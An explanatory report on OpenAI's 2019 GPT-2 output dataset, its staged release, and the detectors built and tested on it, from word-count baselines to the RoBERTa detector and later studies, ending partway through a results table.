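# OpenAI's GPT-2 Output Dataset (2019) and Its Use in Detecting Machine-Written Text

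## Why OpenAI published GPT-2's outputs before its larger models, and what the files contain (February to May 2019)

The GPT-2 output dataset is a collection of about 2.3 million texts that the AI company OpenAI published on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2019. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had announced that February, generated eight out of every nine texts. The rest are web pages written by people. GPT-2 came in four sizes, and OpenAI was still withholding the two largest because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news and spam, but the dataset includes text from all four. Researchers outside the company could therefore study the larger models' output, and look for ways to detect it, before the public could download the models.

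### GPT-2 and WebText

GPT-2 reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To write, a program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

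p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The model can look back over at most 1,024 tokens.

GPT-2 learned its probabilities from WebText, a corpus that OpenAI built for the purpose and did not release. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted a large and varied collection but had found that general crawls of the web contained a lot of unintelligible text. Checking pages by hand would have cost too much, so they relied on Reddit users to filter them, taking only pages linked from posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval from other users. This gave 45 million links, none from after December 2017. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, and some cleaning, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB.

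The four models share one design but differ in size, measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. OpenAI gave the wrong parameter counts in its original posts and paper, and noted the error in a later version of the GPT-2 repository's front page, which DagsHub mirrors. The dataset's file names still use the old figures.

| Size | Label in the files | Corrected count | Layers | Trained model in May 2019 |
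|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117M | 124M | 12 | Public since February |
| Medium | 345M | 355M | 24 | Public from May |
| Large | 762M | 774M | 36 | Partners only |
| XL | 1542M | 1.5B (1558M) | 48 | Partners only |

### Three ways of picking the next token

The model outputs only probabilities. A separate rule, the sampling method, uses them to choose the next token, and the same model produces noticeably different text under different rules. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the" and the vocabulary has just five tokens.

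| Next token | Pure sampling | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| mug | 0.24 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| pot | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |
| sink | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| violin | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Pure sampling draws from the model's probabilities as they stand, so "violin" turns up eight times in a hundred. (OpenAI's name for this is "temperature 1, no truncation". Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and at 1 it changes nothing.)

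Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and gives the rest a probability of zero. With k = 2, only "cup" and "mug" remain. Their probabilities add up to 0.64, so the program divides each by 0.64 to make them add up to 1, and "cup" rises to 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.625.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, in April, a few weeks before the dataset came out. The method fixes a total probability instead of a number of tokens. Starting from the most likely token, the program adds tokens until their probabilities sum to at least p. If p is 0.75, "cup" and "mug" total only 0.64, so the program adds "pot" as well, which brings the total to 0.80. Dividing each probability by 0.80 gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

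Top-k sampling excludes unlikely tokens because there are many thousands of them, and their tiny probabilities add up to a noticeable one. If the unsuitable tokens at each step have a combined probability of 3%, a text of 100 tokens has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, and the model must then continue from it. With k = 40, the setting in the dataset, top-k sampling keeps only the 40 most likely of the 50,257 tokens at each step.

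Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan explain in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) that a fixed k fits some contexts badly. There may be hundreds of sensible choices when the next word is a noun, but only three when it is a preposition. The nucleus, by contrast, grows and shrinks with the context. They also point out that top-k sampling leaves a statistical trace, because a model that never uses its rarer options uses common words too often. This makes the sampling method important to anyone trying to detect the text.

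Cutting the tail can make the text more or less human, depending on whether the model has an opening to continue. *SOL* (2026), a paper on measuring the gap between two bodies of text, compares GPT-2 XL's writing with 5,000 WebText documents. When XL continued the first 35 tokens of a real document, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 came closer to WebText than pure sampling did (a distance of 0.27 versus 0.51). When XL wrote without an opening, pure sampling came closer (0.84 versus 0.91). A second measure, MAUVE, produced the same two rankings.

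### Staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and released a technical paper, sampling code and the Small model with it. It withheld the other three models, the training code and WebText. OpenAI feared that people would use the technology to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate the production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure it was right. It did not expect secrecy to last, since some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped to allow time for a discussion of publication norms and for other people to prepare, and it promised to return to the subject in six months.

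In a May update, OpenAI turned the experiment into a policy with two parts. Under "staged release", it would publish the GPT-2 models from smallest to largest, studying the effects of each release before making the next. Under "partnership-based sharing", it would give selected outside researchers access to the unreleased models in the meantime. The policy created three levels of access.

Anyone could now download the weights of the Small and Medium models. Weights are the trained values of a model's parameters, and whoever has them can run the model without permission. OpenAI judged Medium to be riskier than Small but much less risky than XL, and it thought many groups could already train a model as capable as Medium. It also considered how easily people of varying skill could get coherent text from each size, how soon others were likely to publish a replica, what misuse it had seen so far,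 and how much demand there was for good uses. It admitted it was uncertain about some of these factors.

Anyone could also download a large sample of text from all four models, which is the dataset.

OpenAI at first shared the large and XL models themselves only with partners "in the AI and security communities". By August it had named four: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, a partner signed a non-commercial legal agreement to receive the model, got a secure interface for sampling from it, or both. The report describes the negotiations as extensive, which may explain why there were only four partners.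 OpenAI published the large model in August and XL in November.

### What outputs allow and what takes a model

OpenAI said in its May update that it was releasing the dataset to support research on bias, detection and misuse, which it hoped would give it the confidence to publish the larger models. It expected about 250,000 samples per combination of model and sampling method to be enough for "a wider range of researchers" to study these topics. Solaiman and colleagues later described the purpose a little more narrowly, as training people and classifiers to recognise synthetic text and assessing biases in GPT-2's output.

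A fixed set of outputs is enough for some of this work. A researcher can train a classifier on it, count how often a model uses certain words, or check which occupations it gives to women and which to men. The files cover four model sizes and two sampling methods, so researchers can also see how the results change with each. They don't need the hardware to run a large model, and the files don't help anyone generate new propaganda on a topic of their choice.

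But researchers who have only the files are limited to the text OpenAI chose to generate. With the model itself, they can supply prompts, change the sampling settings, train the model further on other material (fine-tuning), look at its internal activations, or compute the probability it gives to a particular text. Much of the partners' work on misuse relied on this kind of access. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had three sizes of GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and asked people how credible the results were. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing to see whether it would pick up each ideology. Texas was studying how well detection works after fine-tuning, and Oregon was building "bias probes". A quarter of a million random samples would have been little use to the first two projects, and probably not much to the others.

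The published outputs were enough for some kinds of detector but not others. A classifier needs only examples, but a zero-shot detector, which isn't trained on labelled examples, needs a language model to calculate how probable a text is. In May 2019 an outsider could score XL's writing with Small or Medium but not with XL itself. That same month, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented GROVER, a GPT-2-style generator of news articles. The GROVER team thought this kind of gap was a reason to release large models, because in their experiments the best detector of a model's text was the model itself. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release helps defence, but answered that it also enables misuse and that defences can be breached. Publishing outputs was a compromise that gave defenders training data, at much lower risk than releasing the model, but not the tool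 that the GROVER team considered best.

### The files

The dataset contains nine groups of texts. One is human-written text from WebText. GPT-2 generated the other eight, one for each combination of four model sizes and two sampling methods (pure sampling and top-k with k = 40). Each group has a training file of 250,000 texts for building a detector, a validation file of 5,000 for adjusting it, and a test file of 5,000 for measuring how well it works on new texts.

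| Family | Writer | Sampling | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| webtext | People | None | 260,000 |
| small-117M, small-117M-k40 | Small | Pure, top-k | 520,000 |
| medium-345M, medium-345M-k40 | Medium | Pure, top-k | 520,000 |
| large-762M, large-762M-k40 | Large | Pure, top-k | 520,000 |
| xl-1542M, xl-1542M-k40 | XL | Pure, top-k | 520,000 |

The dataset contains 2.34 million texts in 27 files. Of these texts, 1.04 million came from the two models that the public could not yet run. The files are in JSON Lines format, with one record per line. One GitHub user reported that several files contain texts of zero length, which made OpenAI's training code fail.

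In the README, the explanatory file on the repository's front page, OpenAI calls the pure samples "random samples" and mentions no prompt, so the models most likely wrote without one. Users have asked about this, and a question about the prompt was still open in an August 2025 copy of the repository's issue list, Ecosyste.ms' *openai/gpt-2-output-dataset issues and pull requests*. Whether the models had a prompt affects how to use the top-k files. Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2019) observed in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* that a model using top-k sampling without a prompt must begin every text with one of the same k tokens. With k = 40, a classifier can learn those 40 first tokens and do well without learning much about the rest of the text. Prompts avoid that problem, but a detector may then end up judging how well a text follows its prompt.

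OpenAI also published a separate folder of samples from an XL model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, to encourage research on detecting fine-tuned models. This was a realistic worry, because anyone who downloads a public model can retrain it to write in a particular style. Jawahar and colleagues list the reviews in the same quantities as the main families (250,000, 5,000 and 5,000), with human reviews alongside. The reviews are short, with a median of 115 words for the human ones and 141 for the machine ones made with nucleus sampling, so a detector has less text to work with. The 2.34 million total does not include the reviews.

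Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-2-output-dataset*, an index entry from 2024, dates the repository to 3 May 2019 and lists its licence as MIT, which allows commercial use. The repository is only 266 KB because it contains just code and documentation. The texts were stored in Google's cloud until OpenAI moved them to Microsoft's Azure, and the README now gives both locations. Old copies of the download script, such as one on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, still point to Google. OpenAI did not write the web pages in the WebText files, and the README gives an email address where authors who think their work is included can ask for its removal.

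### Whether OpenAI added nucleus samples

Descriptions of the dataset differ on which nucleus samples it includes. The README lists no nucleus files for the main dataset, and the download script does not fetch any. But Jawahar and colleagues list a full set of nucleus texts to go with WebText and cite the repository as the source. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a later survey, mentions nucleus samples only among the Amazon reviews.

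OpenAI evidently added nucleus samples for XL by November 2019, when it released its detector, but never updated the README. A copy of the detector's code on Hugging Face has options to download a set of files named "xl-1542M-nucleus" and combine it with XL's other files. OpenAI's own page on the site lists a training script with the same file name as that code. According to the notes in a copy of OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*, its training data mixed pure and nucleus samples. A user had requested a nucleus version soon after the dataset's release, and that request is now closed.

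It is less clear whether OpenAI published nucleus samples for the other three sizes. It certainly generated some, because Solaiman and colleagues tested detectors on nucleus samples from all four models. They drew p at random between 0.8 and 1.0, so these samples do not share a single setting. Anyone who cites "the GPT-2 output dataset" without naming the files may mean nine families or at least ten.

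### Where the human texts came from

OpenAI's descriptions leave it unclear whether GPT-2 was trained on the documents in the WebText files. The README says they come "from the WebText test set" and that the models were trained on the WebText training set, which would mean GPT-2 was not trained on these documents. In the May update, OpenAI called them "a subset of the WebText corpus used to train GPT-2", which suggests it was. The "train" in the file name "webtext.train" could refer to training GPT-2 or to training a detector. A GitHub user asked in 2025 whether the texts in that file were GPT-2's training data, and the question was open with no comments in Ecosyste.ms' August copy.

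Whether GPT-2 trained on the dataset's human texts matters because training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text. A model may therefore assign a higher probability to a page it trained on than to a similar page it didn't. Zero-shot detectors compare these probabilities. If the human texts were training pages, their scores would be too high, and a threshold set on them could fail on new human writing. A classifier that only counts words is much less affected because it doesn't use GPT-2's probabilities.

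The README is probably right, because it is more specific than the blog post. The blog's phrase can also mean a part of WebText that OpenAI set aside, if "used to train GPT-2" describes the corpus as a whole. A test set existed well before May. An early version of the GPT-2 repository's front page, in a copy on DagsHub, mentions sample prompts from "WebText's test set". Radford and colleagues also held out 5% of WebText when tuning their models. That is about 400,000 documents, more than the 260,000 needed, but they do not say whether this sample was the test set.

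Even if the README is wrong, the effect may be modest on average. Radford and colleagues found that all four models still underfit WebText, meaning they had more to learn from it, and that their predictions on held-out pages were still improving with more training. Such models have usually not memorised most of their training text, but individual pages, especially ones that many sites copy, could still score much higher than they should. A researcher who depends on GPT-2's probabilities can avoid the question by testing on human text from after December 2017, which cannot have been in WebText unless someone had posted it earlier.

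## OpenAI's own detection results, from word counts to the RoBERTa detector (May to November 2019)

OpenAI published two simple detectors with the dataset in May 2019 and a much more accurate one, the RoBERTa detector, in November. All three are meant to distinguish GPT-2's samples from WebText pages. The test files contain equal numbers of each, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

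### Counting words

OpenAI researchers Clark, Radford and Wu described the two simple detectors in notes that accompany the dataset. The better one, the TF-IDF baseline, uses only word counts.

First, the program counts every word and every pair of neighbouring words in a text. "She poured tea" gives five terms: "she", "poured", "tea", "she poured" and "poured tea".

Next, it gives more weight to rare terms. In the standard formula, a term's weight in a text is

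weight = count × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the term. The formula multiplies the count of a word found in half of all texts by 0.69, and that of a word found in one text in 10,000 by 9.2. (TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", the two parts of this product.)

Finally, a logistic regression turns the weights into a verdict. It has a coefficient for each term, positive if the term is a sign of machine writing and negative if it is a sign of a human author. The program multiplies each weight by its coefficient, adds up the results together with a constant to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

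P(machine-written) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the probability is above 0.5, the detector labels the text as machine-written. Training finds the coefficients that best fit the labelled examples.

| GPT-2 size | Accuracy, pure sampling | Accuracy, top-k (k = 40) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 88.29% | 96.79% | 8.5 |
| Medium | 88.94% | 95.22% | 6.3 |
| Large | 77.16% | 94.43% | 17.3 |
| XL | 74.31% | 92.69% | 18.4 |

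These scores are high for a program that takes no account of grammar or meaning, or of word order beyond neighbouring pairs. Text from larger models is generally harder to detect. The detector makes more than twice as many errors on pure samples from XL as on those from Small, but most of the increase occurs between Medium and Large, and Clark and colleagues do not explain why.

Top-k samples are easier to detect at every model size. Clark and colleagues put the difference at 8 to 18 points, but their own figures give 6.3 for Medium. They attribute the difference to GPT-2 using too many pronouns and too few proper nouns. The 40 most likely next tokens often include "he" or "it" but seldom a particular person's name. Top-k sampling therefore replaces many names with generic words, which a detector that counts words picks up directly.

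Accuracy is about 15% lower for short texts of 500 characters, about the length of a long paragraph. Each word is only weak evidence about the author, and a short text has fewer words to combine.

### Scoring texts by probability

The other detector from May is zero-shot, so it needs no training. GPT-2 computes the probability of each token in a text. The product of so many small numbers would be minute, so the program adds their logarithms:

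log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …

It then compares the total with a threshold. Someone still has to choose the threshold and decide which side of it counts as machine-written.

The right side depended on the sampling method. Clark and colleagues found that GPT-2's pure samples were less probable than human text, while top-k samples were more probable. Top-k samples would be expected to be more probable because the method never picks an unlikely token. The result for pure sampling is more surprising, because GPT-2 learned its probabilities from human text and pure sampling follows them exactly.

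*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in its own model, GROVER, and offers an explanation. During training, a language model only continues human writing, but when it generates, it continues its own writing, including any odd word it has just drawn, which takes it further and further from normal language. The paper measured a gap between pure samples and human text that widened as articles got longer.

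A detector that flags improbable text will thus tend to miss top-k samples, while one that flags probable text will tend to miss pure samples. Light truncation could put a text's probability between the two, close to the human level. Zellers and colleagues found such a middle range for GROVER, whose articles were hardest to detect when nucleus sampling used a p of roughly 0.92 to 0.98.

In OpenAI's tests, XL detected its own top-k samples with 81.8% accuracy, about 11 points below the TF-IDF baseline. Solaiman and colleagues later gave a range of 83 to 85%. Using a bigger model as the detector did not help much with top-k text. Small detected XL's samples as well as XL did, and XL was rather bad at detecting Small's. Bigger models did better at detecting pure samples.

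The method was also crude because every logarithm in the sum is negative, so a long text gets a lower total than a short one, whether a person or a model wrote it. Clark and colleagues thought that sorting the probabilities of individual tokens into bins might work better than adding up their logarithms.

### Fine-tuned models

Both detectors got worse when OpenAI tried them on the XL model that it had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

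| Detector | Sampling | Ordinary XL | Fine-tuned XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Top-k | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| Zero-shot, scored by ordinary XL | Top-k | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Zero-shot, scored by ordinary XL | Pure | About 76% | 63.2% |

Clark and colleagues estimated that about half of the TF-IDF baseline's 22.5-point fall came from length, because the reviews are shorter than WebText pages. The change of subject probably explains some of the remaining 11 points or so, since a detector that has learned which words are typical of web pages can't be expected to work well on product reviews, even if nobody is trying to fool it. The test can't separate this effect from that of fine-tuning on GPT-2's style.

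The TF-IDF baseline led the zero-shot detector by 11 points on ordinary top-k samples but trailed it by 6 on those generated after fine-tuning. A trained classifier can become very good at detecting the kind of text it has seen, so its accuracy can fall further when the text changes. The zero-shot detector's "about 76%" comes from adding back the 13-point drop that Clark and colleagues reported for pure samples. It is slightly above the TF-IDF baseline's 74.3% for XL, so their statement that the zero-shot detector was weaker does not seem to hold for XL's pure samples.

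In the README (Hugging Face hosts a copy), OpenAI called these results "some evidence" that adversaries can evade detection by fine-tuning a released model. That wording is fair, since the results cover one model and one kind of text.

### The RoBERTa detector

The detector that OpenAI released in November starts from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook published earlier in 2019. Facebook trained RoBERTa to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap, whereas GPT-2 predicts each word using only the text before it. Using both sides makes RoBERTa poorly suited to writing but good at analysing a finished text.

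OpenAI turned RoBERTa into a detector by adding a layer that outputs two scores, one for "human" and one for "machine", and fine-tuning the model on WebText pages and XL's samples. It did this with two sizes of RoBERTa, which have 125 million and 355 million parameters. When OpenAI's training code combines two sets of machine texts, here XL's pure and nucleus samples, it uses every human text twice, which keeps the two classes balanced. After each pass, the code measures accuracy on the validation files and saves the most accurate version so far.

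In its November announcement, OpenAI reported that the detector recognised text from GPT-2 XL about 95% of the time. According to the model card for the smaller version of the detector, the test consisted of 5,000 WebText documents and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, none used in training and each 510 tokens long, or several hundred words. Many texts people would like to check, such as comments and reviews, are shorter. Solaiman and colleagues found that accuracy passed 90% at around 100 tokens, or some 70 English words, and that training on texts of random length made the detector considerably more accurate on short ones.

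OpenAI also studied whether a detector trained on one kind of GPT-2 text works on another. It trained a detector on each of the 12 combinations of four model sizes and three sampling methods (pure, top-k and nucleus), then tested every detector on all 12, which produced a matrix of 144 accuracies.

The training data's sampling method greatly affected detection accuracy. Detectors trained on top-k samples failed on pure samples. Nucleus samples were the hardest to classify, but detectors trained on them also did well on pure and top-k text. Training on a larger model's samples gave better results, and these detectors also worked well on text from smaller models.

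The zero-shot results suggest why detectors trained on top-k samples fail on pure samples. They learn to look for text that is too predictable, but pure samples are less predictable than human text. The nucleus samples were generated with varying p, so they ranged from heavily truncated to untruncated text. A detector trained on them has to learn signs of machine writing that hold across that range. RoBERTa may also have learned the 40 possible first tokens of unprompted top-k samples, a shortcut that the TF-IDF baseline could hardly use because it ignores word position.

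All 144 tests used WebText as the human writing, so they measure how well detectors handle a new model size or sampling method, but not a new subject. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a new subject is still a serious problem for detectors of the same design. The researchers fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on peer reviews, and it caught every review by GPT-4o while wrongly flagging 0.1% of human ones. Anchor, a specialised detector, caught 63.5% at the same false-positive rate. But another RoBERTa model, trained on a broad collection covering ten kinds of text and 27 language models, caught 80% of the machine texts in that collection and only 4% in a collection of academic writing, at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the researchers left one kind of text out of the training data, the detectors often labelled human writing of that kind as machine-written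 with near certainty.

### How accurate a detector needs to be

In August 2019, three months before it released the RoBERTa detector, OpenAI wrote that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99% on a variety of generated text. It estimated the accuracy of existing methods to be in the low to mid-90s in percent. The RoBERTa detector's accuracy of 95% was at the top of that range but still far below what OpenAI thought real use would require.

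Such an extreme target makes sense if machine-written text is rare. Suppose a website receives a million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are machine-written. A detector that catches 95% of the machine-written posts would flag 9,500. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human posts, that adds 49,500. Only 16% of the 59,000 flagged posts would then be machine-written.

| Machine posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged posts that are machine-written |
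|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (9,500) | 5% (49,500) | 59,000 | 16% |
| 99.9% (9,990) | 0.1% (990) | 10,980 | 91% |
| 99.99% (9,999) | 0.01% (99) | 10,098 | 99% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the false-positive rate, which a single accuracy figure does not show. On a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that catches 91% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones also has an accuracy of 95%. On the million posts, it would flag 9,100 machine-written and 9,900 human ones, so 48% of its flags would be correct instead of 16%. Users can adjust the balance between missed machine texts and false flags by changing the score at which the detector flags a text.

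For this reason, more recent work often starts from the false-positive rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an organisation first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then look for a detector that stays within that cap. Pangram was the only tool they examined that met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. In the example above, even a 0.5% rate would mean 4,950 wrongly flagged posts, at least a third of all those flagged.

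OpenAI concluded that 95% accuracy was too low to rely on a detector alone. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as which account posted a text and when.

### The disagreement with the makers of GROVER

The RoBERTa detector also allowed OpenAI to respond to Zellers and colleagues, who built GROVER and argued that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. They had trained several detectors on 5,000 GROVER articles and 5,000 real ones, then tested them on 8,000 more. The largest GROVER model, converted into a detector, identified its own articles with 92% accuracy. BERT-Large, a Google model that reads in both directions as RoBERTa does, reached 73%.

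This comparison favours GROVER, because the GROVER detector had 1.5 billion parameters and BERT-Large had 340 million. A GROVER detector of about BERT-Large's size scored 81% on the same articles. More than half of the 19-point gap therefore came from size, although GROVER still scored 8 points higher than BERT-Large at similar size.

Zellers and colleagues thought the advantage came from information about where truncation had removed the unlikely words. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, every token comes from the top 96% of the model's distribution, while a human writer has no such limit. If human words followed the model's probabilities, the chance that all n tokens of a human text would fall inside that 96% would be 0.96^n, which is 66% for 10 tokens, under 2% for 100, and about one in a billion for 500. A long text with no token outside the limit therefore almost certainly came from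 the model. However, only the generator's own probabilities give the exact limit at each step, and a different model's probabilities give an estimate.

Solaiman and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-2. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model was consistently more accurate at detecting GPT-2's text than a fine-tuned GPT-2 model of the same capacity. They argued that a model built for analysis can use designs, such as reading text in both directions, that help with detection but are less useful for generation.

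The two findings may both be right. GROVER's developers deliberately trained their detectors on few machine-written examples, because a platform might have caught only a few articles from a new adversary. With the 250,000 examples in each of OpenAI's training files, an unrelated model may be able to learn the signs of machine writing that a generator can detect from the start. If so, publishing a large set of outputs is a good substitute for publishing the model, as long as the adversary generates text from that model in much the same way as OpenAI did. It works less well against someone who fine-tunes the model or uses one whose outputs nobody has collected.

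Zellers and colleagues also tested detectors trained with very few examples from the model they had to detect. With 16 to 256 articles from the largest GROVER, detection was no better than guessing. Adding articles from the next-largest GROVER raised accuracy to about 78%. This supports publishing smaller models or their outputs early, as OpenAI did, though 78% is well below the 92% that detectors reached with a full set of examples from the model being detected.

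Rowan Zellers, the GROVER paper's first author, made the broader case for release in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). He argued that GROVER was too weak and too hard to steer to do much damage. His team's biggest model had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford to train a larger one. He concluded that keeping research models private would mostly hold back people working on defences. He objected that OpenAI had shown journalists its best model in February while offering researchers only a weaker one. He also doubted that giving limited access to a model, without its weights, was a good compromise, because it would probably either fail to stop misuse or hinder research.

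The two groups' release practices were more similar than this suggests. Zellers's team published only its smaller models at first, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking who they were, much as OpenAI did with its partners. Zellers called the arrangement "far from ideal", partly because his team had set the rules alone. The team later made its largest GROVER model public too.

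### Releasing XL and its detector

OpenAI published XL in November 2019, together with the RoBERTa detector. Other groups had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI wanted to complete its staged release as an example for future developers. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, although it had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing. The Cornell researchers' surveys also suggested that XL added little risk. People rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for Large, which was already public, and 6.07 for Medium.

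The release let anyone compute the probability XL gives to a text, which gave defenders the tool that GROVER's makers had asked for. It also let anyone fine-tune XL. The Middlebury researchers had already found that detectors had low accuracy on extremist propaganda they produced with fine-tuned models, though they thought the detectors' results could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

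OpenAI acknowledged that publishing a detector also helps people evade it. A spammer can run each draft through the detector and post only those it labels as human. If the detector catches 95% of drafts, about one in 20 gets through, so the spammer needs 20 drafts on average for each usable post, and generating 20 short texts costs very little. If it catches 99.9%, the spammer needs 1,000 drafts on average.

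## How researchers used the dataset before ChatGPT (late 2019 to 2022)

After OpenAI published GPT-2 XL in November 2019, anyone with the right hardware could generate GPT-2 text. Researchers still used the dataset, partly to avoid generating hundreds of thousands of samples themselves and partly for its human-written texts.

### What fools people and what fools machines

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* used only the human-written part of the dataset, the WebText files. Ippolito and colleagues generated their own samples from GPT-2 Large using pure sampling, top-k sampling (k = 40), and nucleus sampling (p = 0.96). For each method, they paired 250,000 samples with 250,000 WebText excerpts, then dropped every text shorter than 192 tokens, which left a little over 200,000 of each for training. They fine-tuned a separate BERT-Large detector for each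 sampling method.

They also tested how well people could detect machine-written text. Crowd workers did no better than guessing, so the researchers recruited 22 university students and went through ten examples with them as a group before testing them. The table gives accuracies on texts of 192 tokens, where each machine-written text began with one token from a real web page.

| Sampling | BERT | Logistic regression on word counts | Students |
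|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Pure | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k samples were the easiest for BERT to detect and the hardest for the students. Top-k sampling never picks a very unlikely word, so it produces fewer odd phrases that people notice, but it overuses common words. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of top-k output, while human text needed at least 1,100 to reach the same share. Readers don't notice that difference, but they do notice false statements, such as a text that called Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital.

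Ippolito and colleagues concluded that improvements in sampling had mostly made machine text harder for people to spot, while leaving statistical traces that are easy to detect automatically. Their figures support this for top-k sampling but not in general, because nucleus samples were slightly easier than pure samples for both BERT and the students to detect. The human scores are also rough, since they come from 50 machine texts per method, and two students judging the same text agreed only 59% of the time.

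BERT was better at spotting top-k text than its 88% accuracy suggests, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BERT therefore ranked the texts almost perfectly, and most of its errors came from a badly placed threshold.

### The first-token flaw

Ippolito and colleagues added the opening token so that BERT could not simply learn the 40 possible first tokens of unprompted top-k samples. After seeing only two tokens of an unprompted top-k sample, BERT was right about 90% of the time. When the samples started with one token from a real page, that fell to about 65%. The gap shrank as samples got longer, but at 192 tokens BERT was still 6 points more accurate on unprompted samples. Nucleus sampling largely avoided this problem because it chose the first token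 of an unprompted text from an average of 3,075 candidates.

The top-k files that OpenAI released probably have the flaw, since *Feature-based detection of automated language models* (Fröhling and Zubiaga, 2021) describes the texts as generated unconditionally, meaning without a prompt. Counting the different first tokens in one of the files would show whether it has the flaw, because texts generated without a prompt can begin with at most 40 different tokens.

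RoBERTa could use the flaw, but the flaw probably added little to its accuracy on long texts. Fröhling and Zubiaga quote accuracies of 99.1% for OpenAI's RoBERTa models on XL's top-k samples and 96.6% on its pure samples, which don't have the flaw. High scores on very short top-k excerpts are much less trustworthy.

### Matching the human texts to the model

The other warning from Ippolito and colleagues concerns the human-written text used in a test. GLTR, a tool by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), has a language model rank every possible next word, records the rank of the word that actually follows, and counts how many words ranked 1st, 2nd to 5th, 6th to 100th, or lower. Its developers trained a logistic regression on these four counts and reported an AUC of 0.87. When Ippolito and colleagues tried the same method on WebText and their GPT-2 samples, they got only 0.52 to 0.56.

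They thought the choice of human texts was the likely cause. GLTR's human texts came from children's books, scientific abstracts and newspapers, whereas GPT-2 had learned to write like the web pages in WebText. A detector can do well on such a mixture by learning to tell a children's book from a web page. OpenAI's dataset removes that clue, which makes it a harder and fairer test of whether a detector recognises machine writing.

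This can't fully explain the result for top-k samples. GPT-2 Large with k = 40 never picks a word that it ranks below 40th, while people regularly use words that a model ranks below 100th. The four counts should easily separate these samples from human texts, even matched ones, so something else probably also lowered the score. The advice to test with human texts of the kind that someone would want to imitate still makes sense.

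### Model size and sampling method

Fröhling and Zubiaga also used the released Small and XL machine texts, both pure and top-k, together with WebText. They wanted a detector that took little compute and did not need a large language model, so they devised measurements for known weaknesses of machine text. To capture repetition, for example, they counted how many words and word sequences each sentence shares with the one before. To capture incoherence, they tracked whether the people and things in one sentence return in the next, and in what grammatical role. They added counts of names, parts of speech and punctuation marks, and trained a neural network on all of these features.

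| Detector | Small, pure | XL, pure | Small, top-k | XL, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic features | 89.7% | 75.9% | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| TF-IDF | 85.5% | 71.0% | 95.9% | 91.5% |
| Both combined | 91.8% | 78.2% | 97.1% | 92.4% |

The linguistic features did better on pure samples, and the word counts did better on top-k samples. This fits the finding that top-k text reads well but has an unnatural vocabulary. Features based on names and references to them were also more useful for pure samples than for top-k samples.

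The gain is smaller than it appears in the table, because this version of TF-IDF scored one to three points below OpenAI's on the same files. The combined detector was about 4 points better than OpenAI's baseline on XL's pure samples and no better on XL's top-k samples.

Fröhling and Zubiaga also found that many of the human and machine texts were website menus, error messages, source code or gibberish. They repeated their experiments after removing these texts and any shorter than 192 tokens, which cut each training file by 14 to 26%. Accuracy on GPT-2 text rose by 1 to 3 points.

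Their most useful result for anyone facing an unknown generator comes from testing each detector on the other files. The table gives AUCs.

| Trained on | Small, pure | XL, pure | Small, top-k | XL, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, pure | 0.964 | 0.838 | 0.302 | 0.290 |
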